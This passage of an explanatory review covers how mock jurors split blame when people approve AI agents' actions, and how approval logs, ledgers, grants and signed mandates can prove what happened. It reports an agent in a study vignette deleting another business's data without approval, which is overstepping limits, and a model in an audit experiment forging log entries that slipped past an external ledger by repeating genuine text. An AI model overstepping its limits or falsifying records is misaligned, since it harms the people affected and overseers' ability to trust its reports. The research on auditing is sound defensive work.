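Clicking "approve" means agreeing with the machine, and Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge doctors who agree with an AI as well as doctors who disagree. They recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 answers. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with an AI that the hospital used routinely. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

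Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

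| Who judged | Accepted advice to give the standard dose | Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | Rejected advice to give the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

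(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor's choice to accept or reject it made little difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices statistically equivalent, but their test could only rule out a medium or large difference. In the 2020 data, participants rated accepting the unusual dose as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it.

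Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the pattern held, but the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The smaller gap makes the 2021 result a poor guide to how much protection an approver gets from following the AI. It doesn't show that Americans have become less impressed by AI, because the two experiments used different survey panels and slightly different questions.

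These results suggest that a clerk who followed the agent's recommendation to approve an ordinary payment to a known account would have a good defense, even if the payment turned out to be wrong. A payment to a new account is more like the unusual dose. American and German laypeople rated accepting the unusual dose as less reasonable than accepting the standard one, while the German physicians rated the two about equally. The physicians were also more lenient overall. A court that relied on an expert from the clerk's own trade might therefore be more lenient than a jury, although finance differs greatly from oncology and all these physicians worked at academic hospitals.

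Almost every average rating is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable even though it had harmed the patient. But an average of 4.74 doesn't show how many of them would have found the doctor negligent.

### Fault that the AI can't keep

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to divide fault among several parties, which is closer to the dispute over the 48,000 euros than a jury's decision about one doctor. The 199 American participants each judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 records. Each case involved a loss of 100,000 dollars, a victim, a person who used an AI, and the company that built and ran the AI. Before starting, participants learned a simplified version of the negligence test, covering reasonable care, causation and foreseeability.

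The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants split 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and split the 100 percent again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money, and split it once more with a calculator showing what each party would pay or receive.

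In the first phase, 190 participants passed the comprehension checks in both cases, and 69 of them (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One case involved an AI agent. A restaurant owner, who shared a server with a neighbour's electronics shop, told the agent to fix the restaurant's slow website. The agent found the server full and deleted old orders, most of them the shop's, without asking the owner to approve. The AI got some of the fault in about 37 percent of the records for this case. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company that built it.

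The second phase shows where such blame goes when the AI can't keep it. In another case, an author emailed an unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to an AI for feedback. The AI company trained its system on the file, strangers extracted long passages, and the author lost a book deal. Three participants started with the same split, giving the author 10 percent, the AI company 40, the editor 35 and the AI 15. They then disagreed about the AI's 15 percent:

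| Participant | Author | AI company | Editor | Most the author could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

All three participants initially assigned the same shares of blame. The first then gave the AI's whole share to the company behind it. The second scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100 percent, which raised the company's share to 40 ÷ 85, or 47 percent. The third raised the author's and editor's shares and cut the company's. If each defendant pays only its own share, the AI company owes 55,000 dollars under the first split and 30,000 under the third.

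Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". If the company ought to take all of the AI's share, blame leaked to the victim or user in 71 of 97 records (73 percent). If scaling up everyone else's share is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The second measure leaves out two records that gave the AI all of the fault, since there was nothing to scale up. The wide range comes from a disagreement about what should happen to the AI's share. An employer answers for all of an employee's fault, which favours the first measure, but American law more often uses scaling when a defendant is bankrupt or immune, which favours the second.

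Both percentages cover only the records in which the AI was initially blamed. Among all the records that passed the checks, blame leaked in about 18 percent by the first measure and 7 percent by the second. Some of that may be second thoughts, since no comparison group split the fault twice with the AI still available to blame.

In the payment case, the vendor would be the AI company and the clerk's employer would be the user, so blame that moved from the agent to the user would reach the employer first. Nguyen and colleagues link their finding to Elish's moral crumple zone, but the users in their experiment chose to use an AI, and nobody employed them to approve its actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that jurors would move blame from a company to its clerk.

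The third phase tested whether jurors adjust the fault to get the payment they want. Some participants learned a rule with a cliff, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim with half the fault or more. They then crossed a cliff in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without cliffs. One participant reduced the electronics seller's fault from 50 percent to 49, which raised the compensation from nothing to 51,000 dollars, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Nguyen and colleagues use the rarity of such changes to support a proposal on joint liability.

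Another participant raised the AI company's share in the manuscript case from 10 percent to 51, the threshold at which it could also have to pay the editor's share. The participant explained the change by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, which the case didn't mention. If a juror can fill a gap this way, a company has a good reason to keep copies of what its screens showed people. In the payment case, a stored copy of a warning about new bank details would leave a juror much less room to guess whether there was one.

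### A person and an AI on the same team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI. Its four studies had 1,801 participants in total. Each study described a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and made a serious or minor error. The second member was an AI in some versions and a human colleague in others. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the human they were judging.

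In the first study, 302 people imagined themselves on a team that had discriminated against applicants. They gave themselves 7 more points of blame when their teammate was an AI (47.8) than when it was a colleague (40.8). In the second, 602 people judged a stranger, and the difference was 14 points when the team had falsified clients' finances and 11 when it had mixed up file numbers. In the third, with 296 people, the difference was 10 points for irresponsible lending. In the fourth, with 601 people, it was about 9 points when participants judged a person called Jo and 10 when they judged themselves.

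Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the human as freer to choose than the AI, and in the second study this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points. The results would be more convincing if the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, but the same effect appeared in all four studies.

The scale had only two ends, so participants couldn't assign any responsibility to the bank or the software supplier. Jurors who had that option might assign most of the responsibility to them. The extra 7 to 14 points are therefore not 7 to 14 percent of legal fault and should not be added to a clerk's share of the 48,000 euros.

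Participants were also told that the team was responsible for the error and had to divide the responsibility without any evidence of what either member had done. A log entry that contains only the word "approved" gives jurors almost as little information. If jurors react as these participants did, such a record may count against the human, though no one has tested this with an actual log.

People hold a human reviewer less responsible when they know the reviewer played a smaller part in the decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a case about a sentencing recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when the AI made a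 recommendation that the reviewer could examine and change, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors and confirmed the recommendation. The AI's responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

The reviewer who mainly confirmed is similar to an approver who gives nominal review, so the result suggests that people make allowances for such a role. But Liu and Li simultaneously changed what the AI did, what authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so participants may have made allowances for only one of these. It is also unclear from the paper at what stage 18 candidate records dropped out, or why, so the three groups may have been less comparable than they look.

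Responsibility also depends on how precisely the human specified the action. In one study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person and an AI made money by hacking bank accounts. When one told the other to hack, participants blamed the person more, whether the person had given the order or carried it out. When the order was only to make money, they put more blame on whichever one chose to hack, even if that was the AI. Hacking is a crime and a careless payment usually isn't, but if the same pattern held for payments, a manager who told an agent to "pay this month's bills" might get less blame than a clerk who approved a transfer to a particular account.

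### Can all of these results be true?

Some of the findings look contradictory. An AI teammate increased the responsibility assigned to the human in the bank studies, while a more active AI reduced it in the sentencing study. Doctors fared better when they followed an AI, but Nguyen's participants shifted blame onto people who had relied on one.

The studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with an AI and kept the rest of the case the same. Liu and Li always had an AI, and compared a reviewer who did most of the work with one who did little. A person can believe that a clerk is more responsible than the software, and that a clerk who only confirms a payment is less responsible than one who prepares it. The same person could still think the clerk took reasonable care, which is what the mock jurors decided in the cases about doctors.

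The response scale also affects how people assign responsibility. If ratings must add up to 100, lowering one party's share means raising another's. Liu and Li had participants rate the reviewer and the AI separately, and Faas and colleagues also used separate ratings in their drone experiment. The overseers with only one option felt less responsible for a crash but didn't hold the developer any more responsible. If a jury verdict form had required them to divide 100 percent, they would have had to assign the difference to someone else.

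People can also give different answers about who is to blame, who is legally at fault and who should pay. Nyilasy and colleagues asked who was responsible without giving a legal test, while Nguyen and colleagues taught participants one first. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Gabriel Lima and others in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. A juror may feel that the clerk made the mistake but that the vendor should pay for it.

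Experiments with self-driving cars have the same problem. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Edmond Awad and others found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while Matija Franklin and others found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a jury would assign blame for a payment agent's action.

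### What happens in a real trial

Participants in these experiments worked alone, usually online, from about a page of agreed facts, whereas a jury hears witnesses for days and must reach a verdict together. Tobia and colleagues note that their participants heard no competing experts, although a malpractice trial would normally have one on each side. One confident expert on payment software might influence jurors more than the difference between two versions of a vignette.

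Cross-examination would matter particularly for an approval. In the 2026 radiology experiment, participants simply read that the radiologist had looked at the scan twice. In court, the patient's lawyer would ask for proof that the first reading happened, and would ask how long it took and whether the AI's flag was already on the screen. A radiologist who couldn't answer might do worse than one who claimed only a single reading.

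Researchers can study group discussion, but doing so takes many participants. *Diverging Decisions?*, a December 2025 comparison of verdict procedures, recruited 300 people in 58 mock juries and kept 220 people in 49 juries. The researchers excluded two juries for disruption, such as jurors sleeping or refusing to deliberate. The 282 people in the second radiology experiment would make only 47 juries of six. With so few verdicts, it would be much harder to detect a difference like the one between a single and a double reading. Discussion might correct a juror who falsely remembered a warning on the clerk's screen, or it might convince the other five that they had seen it too.

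The samples may also differ from a real jury. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey didn't finish it. Screening like this produces more careful answers, but they are less typical of jurors, since courts don't require a degree.

A more serious gap is that none of these experiments asked people to divide fault between an approver and the approver's employer. The radiologist was the only defendant, the blame scale didn't include the bank, and the restaurant owner had no employer. Older research by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That tendency might help the clerk against the company, but the research didn't involve AI.

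### None of the experiments varied the record

Participants in the bank studies learned nothing about what the human had done, and those in the other experiments read it as an established fact. No participant had to work out the human's actions from a log, and no experiment compared a detailed approval record with a one-line entry. Nyilasy and colleagues list policies that require human approval as still untested. Liu and Li leave open whether people assign responsibility differently when they have evidence that a human really reviewed the decision.

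The results still give some guidance on what to record. If jurors give credit for an opinion formed before the AI's, the company needs to be able to prove the order of events, which a single timestamp on the final click would not show. The software could prompt the clerk to confirm the supplier's account from the company's own files, store the answer and the time, and only then display the agent's proposal.

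Jurors are likely to blame an approver more for ignoring a correct warning, as they did with the radiologists, so the record should show whether the warning appeared on the clerk's screen or only in the agent's log.

The agent's error rate at the time of the approval is also worth recording. Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The error rate could help or hurt a clerk who accepted a bad proposal. The clerk's trust is easier to understand if the agent had been right 9,999 times in 10,000, and harder to excuse if the company knew it was wrong once in 20. In the second case, there would also be the question of why the company gave the clerk only nine seconds per payment.

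A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Each mock jury would hear the same case of a misdirected payment and see one of three records: a one-line entry with the word "approved", a screenshot showing the wrong account number, or a screenshot showing no account number. The jurors would discuss the case and split the fault among the clerk, the company and the vendor. The results from juries that saw only the one-line entry would show whether people treat the word "approved" as proof that the clerk checked.

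## Audits of agent software: what approval logs can prove

A juror who reads an approval log usually has only the harness's record of events. If the harness itself failed, that record may be wrong or incomplete.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. The rest of the record was accurate, but it gave no sign that anything was missing. In the payment case, a missing reply could be the one in which the agent proposed the supplier's usual account before it switched to the new one.

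### Sixteen frameworks and one writer

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep a log to which the software only adds entries, but the harness writes that log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

An AI model made these judgments and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A second model, from another company, also found no such record and disagreed only in giving one framework partial credit. People rechecked some of the study's other judgments, but not these. Most of the frameworks are for coding. The audit covered them as their developers publish them, so it would miss any independent log a company had added. If a company runs one of these frameworks unchanged, its only evidence is what the harness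 itself reports.

Dai and colleagues call a record like this "hearsay". They use the term more loosely than American courts, which usually don't treat automatic log entries as hearsay, but the comparison is still useful because in both cases nobody can test the account against anything else.

### What a hash chain leaves out

Vendors often answer such doubts by offering a tamper-evident log. Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. The next three levels are logs that only accept new entries, logs with a hash chain, and logs with digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

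A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from data. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes the account number in entry 5, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the fingerprints stored in every later entry, and an outside party who had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint could still detect it.

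An event that the harness never logs doesn't break the chain. Suppose the agent makes seven payments and the harness skips the sixth. The entry for the seventh payment then carries the fingerprint of the fifth entry, and every link is still valid. The chain shows that nobody has changed the stored entries, but it can't show that the harness logged every event.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding tool, by adding a hash chain to its log and then making the tool write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the hashes are computed from whatever the tool writes.

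A signature can help show that no manager edited the clerk's approval after the loss, but not that the harness recorded the click correctly.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

An expert who reads the log closely might notice a problem. To test how well this works, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks and gave the records to three AI models. The models correctly identified the software fault the agent had been working on in 91, 81 and 74 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent or less when they saw only the final code.

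Readers were much worse at telling whether a record's account was true. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one item in a copy of each. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and said whether it had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
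| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five unaltered records. Claude had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but it missed half the alterations. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't identify the altered copy when shown both versions side by side, so a cruder forgery would be easier to catch.

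The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and state whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each passage. The share of quotations they claimed had such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that did. An investigator who uses an AI model to summarise an agent's log could easily make the same mistake and describe a payment as "confirmed" because the agent wrote that it was.

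Most logs are probably accurate. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But the readers had no way to tell which records were misleading.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues placed a separate program at both points. It logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed, in a ledger the harness could not write to. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness left out any item that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or changed any item that appears only in its own record.

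In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also found more of SWE-agent's dropped calls, which were real gaps. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the result on false alarms is less convincing. With only the exceptions named in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the records.

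In one test, a model was given the rules and asked to add false entries that would escape detection. It never succeeded with new text, but it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record, until a one-line fix prevented this. The same method would be useful to someone forging an approval log, because a genuine "approved" from one payment could be repeated beside another. Each approval therefore needs its own identifier, and the software should count each approval only once.

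The ledger is weaker evidence in a lawsuit because whoever operates the system also keeps the ledger and could rewrite it. In the payment case, that would be the company or its vendor, and both have an interest in the result. The AI model's provider may hold a better copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

The study also involved no human approvals. The tasks were short coding jobs, and the end-user tools ran with every confirmation answered in advance. A click on an approval page need not pass through the model or start a process, so a ledger kept at those two points might miss it. The ledger could prove that the agent proposed one account and paid another. The company would also need an independent record of the approval page to prove that the clerk clicked, or what the page displayed.

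### When "reject" doesn't stop the payment

An accurate record of the clerk's click can still be irrelevant, because the software's action may not depend on the click. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for this by giving the same system an approval and a rejection for the same action and checking what it did. Under their test, the system fails if it carries out a rejected action, even if it later reverses it. It also fails if it doesn't carry out an approved action that is still possible and whose approval conditions still hold.

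The first test used three AI models to handle online retail orders, with 100 cases each. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In one of the seven failures, a model cancelled one order and then asked again about another cancellation that the user had already approved. In another, a model found a price difference and asked for a new confirmation, which a customer might well have wanted.

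When CrewAI, a popular agent framework, paused for approval in certain workflows with parallel or branching steps, it stored the approval but never carried out the approved action. It lost 336 of 672 approved actions this way, although it correctly stopped all 672 rejected ones. After Deng and colleagues repaired the code that resumes the workflow, it completed all 672 approved actions. The runs repeated 42 proposals many times, so the 50 percent loss rate reflects one bug under particular conditions and doesn't measure how often CrewAI loses approvals in ordinary use.

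Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. If a user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one went ahead, but both did if the user approved each one separately. A log that recorded only the user's decisions would list two valid approvals in either case.

The most worrying results for a payment clerk came from Agno, another framework. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum balance. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer went ahead anyway. In a second test, the user withdrew an approved transfer and approved a different one, but the harness made the first transfer before it processed the new instruction. Both failures occurred in all four relevant runs with each of the three models. In the second test, an investigator who found only the original approval would blame the user for a payment the user had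 tried to stop.

Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and AI models into automatic sequences. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, 55 stopped the action after a rejection and four carried it out anyway. Three of the four sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a social media post without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

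All four workflows contained an approval step and would have passed an inspection that checked only for that step. A diagram of a company's process therefore doesn't show a regulator or insurer that anyone could stop a payment. The company could test this by sending a harmless test payment, rejecting it, and checking whether the instruction still reaches the bank.

These figures can't show how common such faults are, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose problems. They ran the cases on copies so that nobody lost money. But the faults affect blame. If the clerk's "reject" button didn't work, the clerk lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and approving the payment made no difference to the result.

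Where the decision got lost also helps identify who else might be responsible. Deng and colleagues compare the person's decision, the call the model made, the call the harness sent on, and the final effect. If the model made the right call and the harness dropped it, the problem lies in the framework. If the workflow never checked the answer, the problem lies with whoever built the workflow, which may be the company itself. Anyone making this comparison after a loss needs logs of all four.

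### Making "a person approves every payment" checkable

Companies usually describe their controls in a sentence, such as "a person approves every payment". Zhao argues that nobody can check a sentence like this until it is more exact. A claim is auditable when it specifies:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period it covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
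4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The company in the payment case might narrow its claim to the supplier payments above 1,000 euros that the agent made in March. Version 3 of its payment policy would require a signed-in clerk to approve the payee, account number and amount of each payment beforehand. The records would be the agent's log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the bank's list of payments. A customer who reads the narrower claim can see that small payments go out without approval.

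The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim that every payment complied with the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one payment broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that no payment is missing and that every payment complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao applies these verdicts to the firm whose policy requires an approved grant for every email with an attachment.

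| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| An email on 4 March, with the same recipient and file in the agent's log, the grant log and the mail gateway's log | This email complies |
| An email on 6 March, with a click in the chat window but no grant in a complete grant log | This email breaks the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
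| An email for which the agent's log names no grant, sent in an hour for which the grant log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email that the gateway recorded but the agent's signed log omits | Undecidable for this email, because a person could have sent it from the same account |

If the grant log had a gap on the afternoon of 6 March, it would also be impossible to reach a verdict on that day's email. Under American signature law, the click in the chat window could still bind a user who meant it as a signature, even though the firm broke its own policy. Zhao does not settle when such a confirmation should carry legal weight.

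### Why the company's own log can't prove it

Zhao also proves that a log written only by the company and its agent can never support the claim that a person approved everything. The proof is short. Suppose the company's log for March lists 400 payments, each with an approval. At least two histories fit this log:

- The agent made 400 payments, and a person approved them all.
- The agent made 401 payments. A person approved 400 of them, and the harness didn't log the other one.

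The log is the same in both histories, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict for each. To avoid error, that verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A signature or hash chain doesn't help, because it covers the same 400 entries in both histories.

The bank's records would rule out the second history because they would list 401 payments. Zhao's "coverage" condition requires evidence that no action went unrecorded. A mail gateway or a bank can provide that evidence if every email or payment has to pass through it.

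But the bank's records don't show whether a person approved each payment. Suppose there were 400 payments and the harness wrote "approved" beside the last one without asking anybody. The company's log and the bank's records would again be the same as in the honest history. The second condition, authorization, therefore requires independent evidence that a person approved the details that determine what each action does. The third condition is that auditors check completeness separately from integrity, and the aider test shows by experiment why this is necessary.

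Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One payment in the bank's records with no matching grant in a complete grant log is enough to contradict it. To support it, the company needs records that would have revealed any violation. That is difficult for a company that advertises perfect control, but easier in a dispute over the 48,000 euros, where the company only has to account for one payment.

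The proof generously assumes that the independent records are accurate, that the company can't alter them, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. If the whole finance team shares a clerk's password, the grant log will show the clerk's name no matter who clicked. If the company runs its own authorization server, the server's records are independent only if a separate team manages the server and the people who run the agent can't change its log.

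A judge in a civil case could also accept the company's log despite this result, since a well-run system with no history of dropped entries may be convincing enough. Zhao's method is untested. The email records are invented for teaching, and nobody has measured how often auditors using the method reach the right verdict.

### Grants that name the account

The most direct remedy is to move the approval out of the agent's interface. Under Zhao's scheme, the clerk approves the payment with the authorization server, which issues a grant for that payee, account number and amount. Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers an email. A payment system could likewise block any payment without a matching grant, so the approval record would also work as a control.

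Much of the technology exists. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, advise developers to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Their draft relies on OAuth, which people already use to let one app access part of their account with another. It is an earlier version of the Internet Engineering Task Force draft that Zhao quotes. The later draft acknowledges that questions an agent asks its user during a task may need more design work, and Zhao proposes tying each approval given in response to the exact details of the action.

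Broad grants weaken the evidence. A court can learn nothing about the fraudulent account from a permission to "send payments." PYMNTS notes a related problem with shopping agents, which may get access to more of a bank account than a purchase requires. But a separate grant for each of 400 payments would bring back approval fatigue. Zhao allows one grant to cover a batch if it lists the batch's contents. The clerk could then approve the 385 routine payments together, and an investigator could still check each account number.

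A grant should also expire and include its conditions. If the clerk approves a payment "provided the balance stays above 20,000 euros", the system should check the balance at the moment of payment. Agno's failures suggest that storing the approval isn't enough to ensure this. If the clerk withdraws approval, the system must cancel the grant itself, not just add the withdrawal to the conversation as a later message.

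Even a perfect grant doesn't show what the clerk understood. Relying on it could also be unfair to the clerk if the screen displayed only "Pay supplier, 48,000 euros" and the software filled in the account number without showing it. The company should therefore have the clerk approve on a page that displays every detail in the grant.

### Receipts from the other side

The bank's records are useful in the payment case because the bank received the instruction and had no part in preparing it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes collecting similar records from every service an agent uses. Each service would sign a receipt for the agent's request with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. The receipt would include the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of what the agent sent and received.

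Because the receipt contains only fingerprints, the owner also has to keep the original request. If the company stored an instruction to pay account A and that instruction's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the receipt, the company's copy is not what the service received. The public log adds its own timestamp to each receipt, which makes it harder to pass off a backdated receipt signed with a service's stolen key.

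Several products already offer signed receipts for agents' actions, but in most of those Figuera reviews, the agent, its platform or its operator holds the signing key. A company choosing one should ask who signs. If the payment agent's vendor signs the receipts, they have the same weakness as the vendor's log.

Receipts also have limits. An action that never reaches an outside service produces no receipt, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Banks keep payment records anyway, but the website where an agent books a meeting room may never issue receipts. A receipt records what arrived at the service, so it can show that the bank received an instruction to pay the fraudster, but not whether anyone had approved it.

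*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small trusted program that logs every action an agent takes on a personal computer and can hold risky actions until a person approves them. The agent can't alter the log, but anyone with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit its files and rebuild the log. Zhang doesn't claim to prevent this. The design would protect a company against its agent, but it wouldn't protect a clerk if the company, which controls the server, changed the log.

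### Signed mandates

A company can also set the agent's authority in advance, in a document that software can enforce. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) calls this document a mandate and models it on the Italian civil-law contract of that name, by which one person authorises another to act for them. A responsible person signs it digitally. It states which tools the agent may use, with what values, for how long and up to what total. It also states whether each kind of action may run automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden.

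In the payment case, the finance director could sign a mandate with these terms:

| Payment | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 euros, to an account on the approved list | Automatic |
| 10,000 to 50,000 euros, to an account on the approved list | A clerk must confirm |
| Anything else | Refused |

A separate program, which uses no AI, compares every proposed payment with the mandate. It would have refused the 48,000-euro payment before the clerk saw it, because the receiving account was not on the list. When a payment needs confirmation, the screen shows the relevant clause of the mandate beside the proposed action. If the agent passes work to another agent, it can't grant more authority than it has, and any action that needed confirmation before the handoff still needs it afterward.

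The mandate would provide evidence about the finance director as well as the clerk. If the director had allowed automatic payments to any account, the signed mandate would prove who made that choice and when. Racioppi also lets a manager approve an action afterwards, by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. An investigator can then tell a real approval from one added after the problem came to light.

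The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results. He writes that it limits "authority, not competence", since an action can satisfy every term of a mandate and still be a mistake. A fraudster who got the new account onto the approved list would get the payment past the program, leaving the clerk in the same position as before. He also writes that it is not settled doctrine that signing a mandate is a legal act of delegation.

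Payment companies are building a version of this for shopping. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol and gave it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using it, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, as a starting point for common specifications. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the buyer is present:

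1. The merchant signs a description of the checkout, including the goods and the price.
2. The shopping agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on an AI model.
3. The buyer sees the checkout there and signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain the fingerprint of that exact checkout.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return signed receipts.

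This links the approval to the goods as well as to the amount and the payee, which goes further than the dynamic linking in EU payment law. If the agent swaps the goods after the buyer signs, the fingerprints no longer match. The buyer also approves on a trusted surface, a screen that the agent doesn't control, which is a protection an ordinary log can't provide.

A similar design could have helped the company. If the supplier had signed its invoices with its own key, the fraudster could not have changed the account number on one without invalidating the signature. But the company would need to know the supplier's real key, and a fraudster who can persuade a company to accept new bank details might also persuade it to accept a new key.

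When the buyer is absent, the agent signs the final purchase under conditions the buyer signed in advance. The protocol's overview gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars. The merchant can verify that the purchase meets the conditions. But if the conditions don't specify a shoe size, a pair in the wrong size would also meet them, and the signed record would show a valid purchase.

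A signature can show that the checkout was on the screen, but not that the buyer read it. The specification therefore claims too much about the user when it says that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each other party "saw". The protocol also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. If the same company provides the agent, the trusted surface and the payment service, most of the signatures come from that company, and the evidence is less independent than the number of signatures suggests.

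The mandates also don't settle who pays. The overview of AP2 lists the user, the developer of the agent, the merchant and the payment network as parties that might have to pay after a wrong purchase, and offers evidence to help the networks set their own rules. Zhao likewise says that an audit verdict that an email or payment broke a policy doesn't decide whether anyone is legally liable for it.

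The protocol does not cover how to handle disputes or how long anyone must keep the records. It also does not yet give payment companies an automatic way to retrieve the purchase mandate from the merchant or the agent. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, may fill part of this gap. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a proposal under which the companies involved in a card payment could register what the consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction. Until something like this exists, a buyer who disputes a purchase a year later may find that the merchant has deleted the only copy of the checkout that the signatures refer to.

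## Liability rules and proposals, and the weight each gives to human approval

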